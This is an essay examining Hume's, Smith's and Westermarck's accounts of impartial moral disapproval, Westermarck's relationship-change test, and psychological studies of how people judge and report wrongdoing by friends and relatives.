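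Finally, we use words of praise and blame as if we were still judging from this shared position. A diligent servant may inspire more affection in his employer than Marcus Brutus does in a reader of Roman history, but the employer does not call the servant more admirable, because he knows that Brutus would move him more if he were equally close to both. Hume compares this to seeing a beautiful face from twenty paces. It gives us less pleasure than it would up close, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful.

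Hume treats luck in the same way. A generous man in a dungeon can help nobody, and we take less pleasure in his character than in that of a generous man whose help succeeds. We still consider them equally virtuous, because we know a change of fortune could have put either in the other's place. By the same reasoning, a thief who finds the till empty has as bad a character as one who finds three hundred euros in it.

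Hume admitted that people's feelings often do not follow these corrections. We seldom love what is distant and brings us no benefit, and we seldom forgive someone who opposes our interests, even when the opposition is justified. He wrote that experience teaches us to correct our feelings, or at least our language where the feelings are too stubborn. He still considered the corrected standard "sufficient for discourse". Even when we feel sympathy, it may be too weak to make us act. For example, a badly designed house can displease us on the owner's behalf although we would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

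So Hume would not be surprised that the observer condemns her brother's theft as firmly as a stranger's, but feels much less angry about it and does nothing. He says that when we blame an action in ancient history as much as one in our own neighbourhood, we mean that we know it would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were equally near. The observer's verdict would then be a belief about how she would feel in another position. This is a plausible account of many cool moral judgments, but it gives her present feeling a much smaller role than one might expect in a theory that founds morality on sentiment.

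The general point of view also permits considerable partiality in the people we judge. Because human generosity rarely extends beyond friends, family and country, Hume thought that we do not expect the impossible, and judge a man by how he treats those within his own narrow circle. The shop owner counts as part of the thief's circle because the thief has harmed him directly. But someone who is kind to everyone he meets and gives nothing to distant strangers may do very well on Hume's test. An impartial observer can approve of partial conduct, as Hooker's cases showed. Hume set the limits of the circle by asking what people are normally like, and whether he set them in the right place is a separate question.

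### Smith's spectator

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, also started from sympathy but described it differently. On Hume's account, feelings pass from one person to another much as a vibration passes between strings tuned to the same pitch. Smith held that the bystander imagines himself in the other person's situation and feels what he thinks that person should feel. We may therefore blush for someone who behaves badly but is not embarrassed.

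Smith based two kinds of judgment on this. To decide whether a feeling or motive is proper, we imagine being in the agent's situation and compare our imagined feeling with the one he acted on. We approve if they agree and disapprove if they do not. Westermarck gave an example in his 1914 Helsinki lectures, which appeared in English with Pipatti's *Foreword to Edward Westermarck's Lectures on Adam Smith* (2023). When I see someone give money to a beggar, I feel charitable towards the beggar myself, assume that the giver felt the same, and approve of the gift because our feelings match. The observer of the theft would imagine herself alone in the shop, with the thief's debts and an open till. If she still cannot share his willingness to take the money, she finds his motive improper.

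The other judgment concerns merit, or what the agent deserves. To make it, we put ourselves in the place of the person the act affects. Smith held that an act appears to deserve reward if it is the proper object of gratitude, and punishment if it is the proper object of resentment. The word "proper" matters because our sympathy with the victim also depends on what we think of the agent's motive. If the thief were taking back money that the owner had stolen from him, the observer would probably sympathize with his motive and not with the owner's indignation. The two sympathies often conflict. When one man hits another, we may understand the first man's anger and still feel for the man he hit, and our verdict depends on how we weigh the two.

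Smith agreed with Hume that closeness distorts our feelings. From the desk where he wrote, he could see a vast landscape of woods and mountains that seemed no larger than his small window. He could compare their true sizes only by imagining himself at a place about equally far from both. Similarly, to compare our own interests with someone else's, we have to take the view of a third person who has no particular connection with either of us. Smith thought we learn to do this so thoroughly that we hardly notice it. This partly answers Nichols's complaint that sentimentalists make everyday moral judgment too complicated, since a complicated skill can become quick with practice.

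Smith's best-known illustration is an earthquake that destroys China. A humane European who hears of it would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and then sleep soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake. But he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million people to save the finger. Smith concluded that reason, principle and conscience hold our selfishness in check, because benevolence is only a "feeble spark". He described them as an impartial judge within us.

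The impartial spectator does not require us to feel the same about everyone. Smith mocked the moralists who thought it wicked to be happy while anyone else was suffering. He also thought we would strongly disapprove of a man who felt no more at the death of his own father or son than at the death of anyone else's. An impartial spectator can therefore approve of the observer's special grief for her brother, but he would not approve of what her brother did. Smith held that a poor man must not steal from a rich man even if the theft would help the poor man far more than it would hurt the rich man.

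### Judging oneself

On Smith's account, we judge other people before we judge ourselves. Someone who grew up alone could no more think about his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people provide one by showing what they think of us. We learn to anticipate their reactions. Eventually each of us divides himself, as it were, into an agent and a spectator who judges what the agent does.

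Imagining how a spectator would judge us could easily amount to no more than concern for our reputation, but Smith distinguished the two. He thought we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Only a vain man enjoys praise for something he has not done, and a person can be satisfied with a good act that nobody will hear about. The imagined spectator therefore knows more about us than real onlookers do, and we can appeal to him when they misjudge us. The observer of the theft can appeal to him too, by asking whether a well-informed stranger would go along with her lenient feelings towards her brother.

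However, Smith did not think we do this very well. When we are about to act, we are too passionate to see more than briefly how our conduct would look to others. Afterwards we are calmer, but we dislike thinking badly of ourselves, so we avoid thinking about whatever might make the judgment unfavourable. Sometimes we even revive old resentments to justify what we did because of them. Smith used this self-deceit as evidence against Hutcheson's moral sense. He argued that a special faculty for perceiving right and wrong should judge our own passions most accurately, since they are closest to it. Hutcheson could have replied that a faculty can work badly at close range, as eyes do when an object is too near.

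Smith's remedy was to rely on general rules. We see other people do things that shock us, hear everyone around us condemn them, and resolve never to do the same. We form the rule in cases where we have nothing at stake, and can then apply it when we do. The observer learned to condemn theft mostly from thefts by strangers. She can apply that rule to her brother even if her feelings now favor him, though she may still be tempted to classify his theft as borrowing.

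Rules of this kind, like the spectator within, can only be as impartial as the people we learn them from. Smith wrote that the inner spectator often needs a real one to remind him of his duty. He therefore advised people in distress to seek the company of strangers, who will indulge them less than their friends do. But when two nations are at war, the neutral nations that could judge fairly are too far away to matter. Each citizen cares only for the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his hostility, so cheating the enemy brings hardly any disgrace. Smith thought that hostile factions within a country were often worse. Both sides despise the few people who keep their judgment, and partisans imagine that even God shares their prejudices. He considered faction and fanaticism by far the greatest corrupters of moral feeling. His account of conscience helps explain why, since people who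 learn to judge themselves from onlookers who share a bias will probably acquire it too. Some people hope AI might provide an impartial spectator, but it could become biased in the same way if it learned from only one side.

### What Westermarck took from Smith

Westermarck studied Smith closely in the 1890s, while he was working out his own theory, and told his students in 1914 that he had learned more from Smith than from any other moral philosopher. In *Morality Made Visible* (2019), Pipatti argues that Westermarck's account of the moral emotions built on and responded to Hume's and Smith's, and that he combined it with Darwin's theory of evolution and comparisons between societies.

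Westermarck mainly took from Smith the link between disapproval and resentment, and between approval and gratitude. Smith had objected to Hume that we can't approve of a virtuous man in the way we approve of a well-built house. Westermarck agreed, and thought retributive emotion explained why. In his view, we regard someone as the cause of pain, and so resent him, only if the pain resulted from his will. This would explain why we direct moral judgments at what people will, a claim he complained Kant had made without explaining it. Westermarck also found in Smith the idea that anger and gratitude become moral when they are disinterested and impartial. As Pipatti points out, he added that they must have a certain generality, meaning that we assume most other people in our society would react as we do.

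But Westermarck doubted that we usually put ourselves in the agent's place and imagine performing the act. He suggested that moral emotions arise by "a much simpler process", in which we attribute a motive to the agent and respond to it. He also denied that sympathy is always involved, and gave the example of incest, which he thought people condemn out of aversion.

This makes the theory more realistic about quick judgments, but it also removes the step in which Smith's observer imagines how the theft looks to someone unconnected with the thief, and so might discover that she has been too lenient. Westermarck's observer only has to assume that her disapproval is impartial. Pipatti says that Westermarck read the impartial spectator mainly as a description of how uninvolved people respond to others' conduct. Smith's spectator is also a standard that people can fail to meet. If the observer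 is milder towards her brother without realising it, Smith could say that she has not yet judged the theft properly, whereas Westermarck would still class her feeling as moral disapproval, though partial.

### Warranted anger and actual anger

Several philosophers now avoid Hume's problem by making wrongness depend on which feelings an act warrants, as Gibbard does with guilt and anger. An observer can then consistently judge that anger at her brother would be warranted even if she feels none. Her judgment can be as steady as the norms for anger she accepts, even if her feelings fluctuate.

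Some reasons for or against feeling angry at a thief have nothing to do with what he did. Anger might make the observer ill, or the thief might be her brother, who is in hospital, and anger would be unkind. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson insist on separating such reasons from the question of whether an emotion fits its object. A joke can be funny even if it would be cruel to laugh. Similarly, loyalty bears on whether the observer should be angry with her brother, but not on whether his theft merits anger.

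However, appealing to warrant does not guarantee impartiality. An observer might accept a norm on which anger is warranted towards any thief except her own brother. She would then judge by what she takes to be warranted and still be partial. We could exclude the norm because it mentions a particular person, but she might replace it with one that exempts everybody's brothers from their sisters' anger. That norm applies to everyone alike, but her verdict would still depend on who committed the theft. We therefore need a further explanation of why a verdict of wrongness should hold for observers with different ties. Gibbard's explanation is close to Hume's, as he thinks people discuss norms for feelings largely because they need to coordinate with one another.

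Kauppinen, who traces moral attitudes to impartial sympathy, stays closer to Smith. On his view, people regulate their emotional reactions by reference to an ideal standpoint, which they can do without calculating each time. The observer may deliberately think about the owner's loss, or remember how she reacted when someone else's brother stole, and find that her anger changes. Feeling has a larger role here than warrant theories require, because the aim is for her to respond differently, not only to judge that another response would be correct. The proposal therefore depends on how far people can change what they feel. Experiments that prompt people to take a detached view can help show this.

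Prinz relies on the emotional dispositions that people actually have instead of an ideal, and Kauppinen describes the result as relativist. Like the tendencies in Westermarck's theory, these dispositions outlast passing moods, so the observer need not feel angry at the time. But an observer's affection for her brother is also a lasting disposition. If it means that his thefts will never anger her, it is harder for Prinz to say that her judgment needs correcting. His best reply would probably be that her sentiment is directed at stealing as such, and that she fails to apply it to her brother. This is plausible if she condemns theft in general and is embarrassed to discover the exception, but it does not help if she notices the exception and is content with it. A relativist may accept that in that case her judgment needs no correction.

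### Does the correction depend on reason or on a moral ideal?

Critics object that sentimentalists can correct biased feelings only with the help of something their theory was meant to replace, such as reason. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argued that morality moves people to act, that reason alone never does, and that moral rules therefore cannot be conclusions of reason. But when he explains how we correct for distance, he appeals to reflection and remarks that we say "reason requires such an impartial conduct". Smith likewise names reason first when he describes what restrains us from sacrificing the people of China to save a finger.

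Hume and Smith can both explain this correction without saying that reason supplies the verdict. By "reason" in this context, Hume meant a calm passion that arises from taking a distant or general view. Working out how we would feel if we were closer to Brutus does involve reasoning in the strict sense, but only about a matter of fact, and Hume had always allowed such reasoning to guide our passions. Smith, too, went on to describe the motive as a love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own character.

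Hume admitted that our feelings often do not follow the correction, which makes this answer less convincing. If the observer only knows that a stranger's theft would have made her angrier, and this knowledge leaves her unmoved, her judgment looks much like the inactive conclusions he attributed to reason. Hume maintained that the calmer sympathies are constant enough to counterbalance our own interests even in practice, but he offered little evidence for this claim about how people behave.

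Another version concerns moral ideals. Hume argued that a mistake about what is right cannot be the original source of immorality, because there must already be a right and a wrong to be mistaken about. A critic can argue similarly that if we correct our feelings because it would be unfair to favour a brother, we must already have an idea of fairness and cannot have acquired it from the corrected feelings. Smith is more open to this objection than Hume. He wrote that our judgments of ourselves refer to what the judgment of others is, would be on a certain condition, or "ought to be", and he called the spectator fair and equitable. If a fair spectator is one who judges as he ought to, it is uninformative to say that we ought to judge as he does.

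Smith's defenders can define the spectator without moral words, as someone who knows the facts, has no connection with either party and has normal human sympathies. We can recognise such a person without a prior idea of fairness. Critics can still ask why anyone should care about this person's reactions rather than a sister's. Sentimentalists answer that we need to live and talk with people whose ties differ from ours. Others will soon ignore a speaker who calls a man wicked whenever he harms her friends and decent whenever he helps them. People can therefore have a motive to adopt a common standpoint before they have any ideal of impartiality, and may later come to value it for its own sake. Westermarck reversed the rationalist order of explanation, suspecting that Kant's supreme principle of reason rested on the impartial character of moral emotions.

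As an explanation of how people came to correct their feelings, this is not circular, and I see no reason to think it incomplete in principle.

However, this account explains only as much impartiality as people need to get along. A standpoint has to be shared by the people who talk to each other, and they may not include everyone an act affects. Suppose the observer discusses the theft only at family dinners, where everybody is fond of her brother. They all agree that he was under great pressure, and they have no practical need to consider how the shop owner sees it until she has to discuss the theft with the owner or his friends.

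Tomasello's account of how moral feeling evolved suggests a similar limit. According to Kauppinen, Tomasello thinks that competition between groups made early humans more dependent on their own group and more hostile to others, which favoured individuals who could see their own conduct as the group saw it. Someone who felt indignant would then assume that anyone, or at least any of "us", would feel the same. This could explain why the observer corrects for being the thief's sister, but not why she should correct for being in the thief's group when the victim is an outsider.

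Hume believed that we readily extend our concern to cases that resemble familiar ones, although he conceded that our praise and blame become fainter and more doubtful as people become more remote. This habit of generalising may well take people further than their practical needs require. But if a critic says that the family at dinner ought to consider the shop owner even though nothing obliges them to, the sentimentalist cannot defend that claim by appealing to practical needs. He can endorse it from his own wider sympathies or accept an ideal of impartiality that those needs do not fully explain.

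## The test of impartiality: change the observer's relationships and nothing else

People may correct their feelings because they have to get along with others or because they value fairness. In *Ethical Relativity*, Westermarck describes a way to test whether they have succeeded. In this relationship-change test, we imagine changing the observer's ties to the wrongdoer and the victim, but not their tie to each other, and ask whether the observer's disapproval would change. The woman's disapproval of the theft is partial to the extent that she would condemn it less if the thief were her brother.

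Westermarck reached the test by widening a simpler one. When a man condemns an act that harmed him, others may suspect that he is only complaining about his own loss. Westermarck argues that the man can defend his condemnation as moral only by pointing out that he would have judged the same way if somebody else in similar circumstances had been the victim. This would make his judgment disinterested, but he might still judge his friends more leniently, so Westermarck extended the requirement to friends and enemies, both as wrongdoers and as victims.

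### The test as a formula

Westermarck stated the test in words, but a formula makes it easier to see what changes and what does not. Let D be the strength of an observer's disapproval. It may depend on four things:

- a, the act, including the harm it did, the wrongdoer's intentions and the other circumstances
- r, the tie between the wrongdoer and the victim
- w, the observer's tie to the wrongdoer
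- v, the observer's tie to the victim

Disapproval is impartial if, for any given a and r, replacing w and v with other ties makes no difference:

D(a, r, w, v) = D(a, r, w′, v′)

Disinterestedness covers the extreme case in which the observer is the victim. The observer can also be the wrongdoer, since Westermarck applied the same standard to remorse. He remarks that a man who has lost a game may be as annoyed with himself as a man who has cheated. Each could test whether his annoyance is moral by asking whether he would condemn another player who had done the same, and probably only the cheat would.

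An observer can satisfy the equation and still judge badly. Someone who feels nothing about any theft satisfies it, and so does someone who thinks every thief deserves to die. The test shows only whether an observer's ties affect her disapproval, and we need other grounds to decide how strong her disapproval should be.

### A worked example

An observer with ties to both parties may be lenient towards a friend who did wrong and unusually severe towards someone who wronged a friend. To separate these effects, we need four versions of the theft. Suppose that she rates each from 0 (not at all wrong) to 100 (extremely wrong). The thief and the shop owner are strangers to each other in every version, and the facts of the theft are the same. These ratings are invented:

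| | The owner is a stranger to the observer | The owner is the observer's friend |
|---|---|---|
| The thief is a stranger to the observer | 70 | 82 |
| The thief is the observer's friend | 55 | 67 |

When she knows neither man, she rates the theft at 70. If the thief is her friend, leniency lowers her rating by 15 points, to 55. If the owner is her friend instead, anger on his behalf raises it by 12 points, to 82. When both are her friends, the two effects nearly cancel out, and she rates the theft at 67.

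A study that left out some of these versions could be misleading. If researchers compared only a friend of the observer who robs a stranger with a stranger who robs a friend, they would find a gap of 27 points but could not tell how much of it came from leniency. If they compared only a stranger who robs another stranger with a friend who robs another friend, they would find a gap of 3 points and might conclude that the observer was almost impartial.

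The rating of 70 is a point of comparison and may not be right. Perhaps she is too hard on thieves she does not know, and 55 is closer to what the theft deserves. The 15-point difference measures how far friendship moves her judgment, and it is evidence of partiality even if friendship made her judgment more accurate.

Westermarck meant an imagined change, which anyone can try on her own feelings. But a person who compares the versions side by side will see what is being tested, and may match her answers to look fair. Researchers can avoid this by randomly giving different versions to different people. They then learn only about averages, which may hide the fact that some people are more lenient towards friends and others are harder on them. The test requires only a change in the description of a case, so researchers can also apply it to a language model.

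### Why the tie between wrongdoer and victim has to stay the same

The relationship between the people involved is often part of what makes an act wrong. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, give the example of someone who could easily feed a hungry person but does not. We are likely to blame a mother severely for not feeding her hungry child, but unlikely to blame a restaurant owner for turning away a hungry customer who cannot pay. An observer who knows none of these people can draw the same distinction, so drawing it is not evidence of bias.

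Westermarck's example is a rule that forbids people to cheat members of their own group but allows them to cheat foreigners. An observer who applies it impartially has to accept that foreigners do no wrong when they cheat her compatriots.

We can easily change the tie between thief and victim by accident, because family relationships are connected. If the thief is the observer's brother and the victim is her mother, the thief has robbed his own mother. Suppose she condemns him more than she would condemn a stranger who robbed another stranger. She may be angry on her mother's behalf, or she may think it especially bad for anyone to steal from his mother. To find out, we should compare her reaction with her reaction to a stranger who robbed his own mother.

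Earp and colleagues measured how much the relationship between two parties matters to an observer outside it. They first asked a nationally representative sample of 423 people in the United States to rate how far each of twenty common relationships should ideally serve certain functions, on a scale from −100 to +100. The analysis used four of these functions: care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. Participants thought housemates should reciprocate (87 on average) much more than care for each other (25). They thought the relationship between a boss and an employee should involve hierarchy (85) but little care (8). For romantic partners, they rated care, reciprocity and mating between 85 and 95.

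The researchers then chose ten of these relationships and twelve everyday acts that would tend to undermine one of the functions, such as walking away from someone who is crying. Another 1,320 Americans each considered one relationship and rated how wrong the twelve acts would be within it. In general, the more strongly the first group had expected a relationship to serve a function, the more wrong the second group rated acts that undermined it. A model combining these expectations with how likely each act was and how specifically it undermined one function accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in average wrongness ratings. Expectations alone accounted for 30 per cent and the likelihood of the act alone for 8 per cent, so participants were not merely condemning whatever seemed unusual.

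The wrongness ratings did not reliably depend on how closely related, intimate or interdependent the two people were. They seem to depend more on what people expect of a relationship than on how close it is.

Earp and colleagues call their predictions "highly precise", which overstates their precision. When they compared pairs of relationships, differences in expectations correlated only moderately with differences in moral judgment (0.43), and for reciprocity there was no reliable correlation. They suggest this is because they had combined two kinds of reciprocity, one in which strangers who trade keep track of what each owes the other, and one in which friends respond to each other's needs. All the participants were from the United States, and other societies may expect different things of the same relationships.

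Family obligations have a similar effect. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) reports five experiments on how Americans judge people who help relatives or strangers. In one story, John helps a new neighbour carry her furniture. The neighbour is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen for years. In other versions, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in and he helps only one, or he stays in his flat and plays video games.

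When only one person needed help, participants in the first experiment thought slightly better of a man who helped a stranger (6.27 out of 7 for moral goodness) than of one who helped a relative (6.07). This difference was not reliable in every later experiment, but it reappeared when the researchers combined the experiments. When the man had to choose between helping a stranger and helping a relative, participants thought better of him if he chose the relative (5.35 against 4.91), and this held in all five experiments. They also thought it worse to neglect a relative than a stranger. On the fourth experiment's nine-point scale, where 5 was neutral, people who neglected a relative scored 4.28 and people who neglected a stranger scored 4.80.

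The fifth experiment included people whose roles require impartiality, such as a professor who has time to meet only one of two students. When one student was her cousin's daughter, participants thought better of the professor if she met the other student (4.65 out of 7) than if she met her relative (4.30). Participants seem to have considered what someone in that position owed to each person, and did not assume that family always comes first.

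Most of these ratings concern how good a person is, so they tell us more about approval than disapproval. The measure of obligation also has a weakness. Participants rated how far John had fulfilled or violated an obligation only after learning what he had done, so they may have inferred the obligation from their opinion of him. McManus, Mason and Young accept this criticism in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, and correct for it in two further experiments with 1,310 people by asking about obligations before revealing who helped whom. Participants again thought people owed more to relatives than to strangers, and more to siblings than to cousins.

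The participants in these experiments did not know the people in the story. In the formula, the researchers changed r and left w and v alone. The results show that outsiders hold people to different standards in different relationships, but not that observers favour their own friends or relatives. Researchers could use John's story to test impartiality by comparing an outsider's opinion of him with that of the cousin he neglected. If the cousin condemned him more, her tie to the victim might explain the difference, since she is the victim herself.

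### What can be mistaken for partiality

It might also be explained by what the observer knows. The cousin may know that John ignored three messages from her that morning. People usually know more about those close to them, so a difference in knowledge can look like a difference in loyalty. A woman who knows that her friend has never stolen before has some reason to think that he was desperate, but she knows nothing about the stranger. If she would be equally lenient towards a stranger with the same record, her leniency comes from how she understands the act, not from her tie to the thief. Knowledge can also make her harsher, for example if the victim is a friend who she knows needed the money for rent.

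An experimenter can reduce this problem by describing the stranger in as much detail as the friend. But participants may still doubt that a real friend would do what the story describes, and imagine excuses for him. The experimenter can ask them why they think the friend did it and whether he is likely to do it again. If they give a friend the benefit of the doubt on evidence they would not accept for anyone else, they are still being partial, but in what they believe about the facts.

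The consequences of acting against someone can mislead us too. In studies McManus cites, people say they are less willing to report a brother than a stranger for the same crime. An observer who reports her brother may lose her family's affection and perhaps her share of his rent. These losses could deter her even if she disapproved of both crimes equally. The comparison would be fairer if she stood to lose as much by reporting the stranger, for instance because he was her employer's son.

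The observer may also stay silent because she believes siblings owe each other loyalty. She can hold this belief impartially if she excuses other people's sisters too. Westermarck likewise did not find it unreasonable to put the welfare of one's own family or country first, but added that he had to allow everyone else the same preference.

People differ in how strongly they hold such beliefs. In the follow-up experiments, McManus and colleagues found that participants who cared more about family values thought that others owed more to their relatives. Researchers who have one group judge relatives and another judge strangers therefore have to make sure that the two groups hold similar beliefs, either by assigning participants at random or by measuring the beliefs.

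### Four measures of disapproval

D could stand for the observer's anger, her judgment of how wrong the theft was, her willingness to report it, or the punishment she would choose. Each of these can change separately, so a study of one may give a different answer from a study of another.

Anger is closest to what Westermarck meant by disapproval, but it is also the feeling affection most obviously weakens. If the observer is less angry with her brother than with a stranger but considers his theft just as wrong, she would seem partial in a study that measured her anger but not in one that measured her verdict.

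If she believes the same facts in both versions but her judgment of wrongness changes, that is the most direct evidence of partial judgment. She may only be being tactful about her brother, though, so it is better to ask her in private.

Willingness to report is the weakest measure of disapproval, because fear and loyalty affect it so strongly. Punishment is a better measure, but she may think that her brother deserves prison and be unable to bear the thought of sending him there. It would help to ask her both what sentence a court should give him and what sentence she would give him herself. The second answer is particularly relevant to Westermarck's view that disapproval includes a wish to make the wrongdoer suffer. If this wish disappears when the thief is her brother, part of her disapproval has disappeared too on that view, even if her verdict has not changed.

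### Real and apparent impartiality

Westermarck holds that an emotion can be moral without passing the test, because its impartiality may be "real or apparent". It is enough that the person tacitly assumes her feeling does not depend on her relationships, or even that she is "not knowingly partial". The second condition is weaker because she need not believe that her feeling is independent of her relationships. She may never have thought about it, as long as she does not believe that her feeling depends on them.

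Westermarck's example is a tribesman who condemns the killing of anyone in his own tribe and praises the killing of someone in another. His judgments do not fit a general rule that people should not kill members of their own tribe but may kill outsiders. He could apply that rule impartially, because it refers only to the tie between killer and victim. But if raiders from a neighbouring tribe killed one of his people, the rule would require him to praise them for killing an outsider. He would condemn them instead, because the victim belonged to his own tribe. Westermarck admits that the tribesman does not reason from any such rule and that his own relationships influence his blame and praise, but still thinks we can hardly deny that these judgments express moral emotions.

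An emotion can fail the relationship-change test and still be moral, so the test's most plausible purpose is to show whether a person can go on assuming that she is impartial. If the observer imagines her brother as the thief and finds that she would excuse him, she has to change her reaction, point to a relevant difference, or admit that she was partial. Westermarck thought that people are far too ready to believe in relevant differences, and that they may need to reflect to discover whether their impartiality is real.

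If a moral emotion must not be knowingly partial, self-knowledge can make an emotion less moral, which is odd. Suppose two women are equally angry with a man who robbed their friend. Both would be less angry if he had robbed a stranger, but only one of them has noticed this. Only the woman who hasn't noticed disapproves morally, although they feel the same.

Westermarck could reply that the second woman's anger is a mixture. He says that a moral emotion remains moral when something non-moral intrudes on it, and quotes Hume's remark that we seldom fail to think an enemy vicious. In the invented ratings, 70 of the 82 points would then be moral disapproval and 12 would be personal. This reply works for added anger, but not so well for leniency. When the observer rates her friend's theft at 55, affection has removed some of the disapproval she would otherwise have felt, so there is no personal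 component to set aside. It is unclear whether the remaining disapproval counts as moral once she knows why it is so mild.

Requiring only that people be unaware of their partiality is also too weak. The chimpanzee that hit Köhler for punishing a member of its group did not know it was partial, since it presumably could not think about partiality. By this standard its anger would count as moral disapproval, and the difference between moral and sympathetic resentment would disappear. Westermarck's theory is more convincing if it requires people at least to assume, however vaguely, that an impartial judge would agree with them.

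### Could evidence refute the definition?

Because Westermarck's definition allows for unnoticed bias, showing that people are biased cannot refute it. If experiments found that everyone was lenient towards friends, he could say that those who had not noticed their bias were expressing moral disapproval and that those who had noticed it were expressing personal feelings. No result of the relationship-change test would count against him. This is a problem if he was giving a psychological account, which ought to be open to evidence, but not if he was only announcing how he intended to use the word "moral". Stroup (1980) argues in *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism* that he was giving a psychological account of how people form moral concepts, not a logical analysis of what moral statements mean.

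Westermarck's account implies that people who sincerely call an act wrong usually assume that their ties have nothing to do with it. Researchers could test this by asking them whether someone who knew neither party should agree. If many people readily answered that their verdict reflected their own friendships, and still insisted that the act was morally wrong, the assumption would not be characteristic of moral disapproval. The account would also be weakened if people made the same assumption just as often about feelings they regard as personal, such as jealousy or a grudge, because it would then not distinguish moral feelings from others.

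Researchers could also show people that they had judged a friend and a stranger differently. If Westermarck is right, they should feel some pressure to revise one of the judgments or justify the difference. People can easily invent a justification, so the researchers would have to check whether they accept the same one for someone else's friend. If most people saw no need to do either, that would be strong evidence that they had not taken their disapproval to be impartial.

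Such studies should ask about more than belief in objective moral facts. Stroup points out that someone who accepts Westermarck's relativism gives up that belief but still has moral emotions. Such a person can still believe that her anger at a thief does not depend on whether she knows him. The relationship-change test can show that this belief about her own feelings is false, whether or not there are moral facts.

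## Disapproval when the wrongdoer is a friend or relative

Psychologists have often run one half of the relationship-change test, varying only the observer's relationship to the wrongdoer. Most of these studies asked people whether they would report the offence. Some also asked about anger, wrongness or punishment, and the relationship did not affect all of these answers in the same way.

### Telling the police

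*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies that gave 2,847 participants scenarios in which the wrongdoer was either someone close to them or a stranger. The offences ranged from illegally downloading music to blackmail and assault. Participants consistently expected to protect people close to them, whatever their own gender, politics or sensitivity to disgust. The psychologist Walter Sowden introduces the studies in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology with an example in which you see someone steal a phone from a shop and a police officer then asks what you know.

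The difference grew with the seriousness of the offence. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, count more than 25 American experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, that found the same tendency. They estimate the effect for severe offences at 0.9 standard deviations. If answers follow a normal distribution, the average person thinking of someone close is more protective than about four out of five people thinking of someone distant.

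*Our Dictator Called Love*, which repeats an experiment by Berg, Kitayama and Kross (2021), reports that participants were less willing to protect someone who had committed a severe crime than someone who had committed a minor one. But the gap between close and distant wrongdoers was wider for severe crimes, so willingness to protect must have fallen further for distant wrongdoers than for close ones. Partiality in reporting is therefore greatest when the victim has most to lose. Many people would not report even a stranger for downloading music, so friendship makes little difference. They would report a stranger for assault but are more reluctant to report a friend, so the difference is larger.

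The replication also found no significant difference between relatives and romantic partners. But people paid more attention to details about the wrongdoer when he was close to them, and more to details about the crime when he was not. An observer reading about her brother may therefore gather different facts than she would about a stranger, without distorting any of them.

Berg and colleagues' own explanation is based on expectations. Using questionnaires and recordings of brain activity, they found that any crime violates people's expectations, but a crime by someone close violates them more. This could weaken or strengthen their disapproval. A sister who never expected her brother to steal may look for an innocent explanation, or she may be more shocked by him than by a stranger who did the same.

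### Seeing oneself from outside

Weidman and colleagues also tried to reduce the tendency to protect friends and relatives. They asked some participants to use self-distancing, which meant thinking about the dilemma in the third person, with their own names instead of "I" and "me". A participant named Anna, imagining that she had seen the theft, would ask herself what Anna should tell the officer. This made people more willing to tell the truth about a friend's severe offence but not about a mild one, perhaps because there was less partiality to correct when the offence was mild.

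The technique resembles Smith's advice to look at our own affairs as a third person would. It is encouraging that such a small change in wording can have an effect, but the effect was on what people expected they would tell the police. Sowden thinks the third person helped participants reason more objectively. If so, Anna may have become angrier with her friend, as we would expect from Kauppinen's account of regulated feeling, or her feelings may have stayed the same while she remembered what she would want anyone else's friend to do. She may also have become less afraid of losing him. Researchers would have to measure anger and judgments of wrongness along with the decision to report to decide between these explanations.

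### The United States and Japan

Since the earlier experiments on reporting were American, Baldwin and colleagues compared the United States with Japan. People in a less individualistic society might feel more closely bound to their friends and relatives and protect them more, or they might put society before any particular person and protect them less. Four studies, with a reported 2,688 participants, supported the second prediction.

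In the first study, 361 Americans and 336 Japanese named a real person they were close to or distant from. They then imagined seeing this person commit a serious or a minor crime, and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to protect him from the police. Americans averaged 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant, a gap of about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The Japanese averaged 3.56 and 3.15, a gap of about 0.3 of a standard deviation. People in the two countries gave similar ratings for distant wrongdoers, so they differed mainly in how likely they were to protect someone close.

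American and Japanese participants also disagreed about what loyalty requires. Americans tended to consider it loyal not to report the wrongdoer, especially if he was close to them. Japanese participants were more inclined to call it loyal to report him, whoever he was. But they found decisions about people close to them harder than Americans did, and were less satisfied with their choices.

Japan and the United States differ in many ways, so the researchers tried to change the relevant norm directly. They asked 941 Americans to imagine living in a human colony on a planet called Zorp. In one version, colonists base decisions on what is best for themselves and their friends, and in the other, on what is best for the whole colony. Participants were less protective when the norm was to consider the whole colony, by 0.36 of a point on the six-point scale.

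Baldwin and colleagues rightly take this as causal evidence that norms which put society first make people less protective of wrongdoers. But the norm made participants more willing to report close and distant wrongdoers by about the same amount, and the gap between the two did not reliably shrink. By the relationship-change test, participants became stricter but not more impartial.

The last study, with 399 Americans and 407 Japanese, included a version in which the participant was the victim of the crime. In that version, the difference between the countries disappeared. Japanese participants were about half a point more protective of a close wrongdoer when he had harmed them than when he had harmed somebody else. The researchers' explanation is that a crime between friends is a private matter in which society has little interest. Another possible explanation is that only the victim may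 waive a complaint, so a bystander cannot waive the shop owner's, much as Cottingham's judge cannot give her cousin what belongs to someone else. On either explanation, people can choose not to report a friend who robbed them without thinking that he did less wrong.

### Protecting someone and thinking it wrong

Sowden and his colleagues considered two explanations for why people protect their friends. People might see an offence as less serious when a friend commits it, or they might see it as just as serious but deal with it differently because they have a stake in what happens to the friend. When asked for their reasons, participants said that lying was in their own interest and their friend's, and that they would discipline the friend themselves. Sowden concludes that they knew very well the friend had done wrong.

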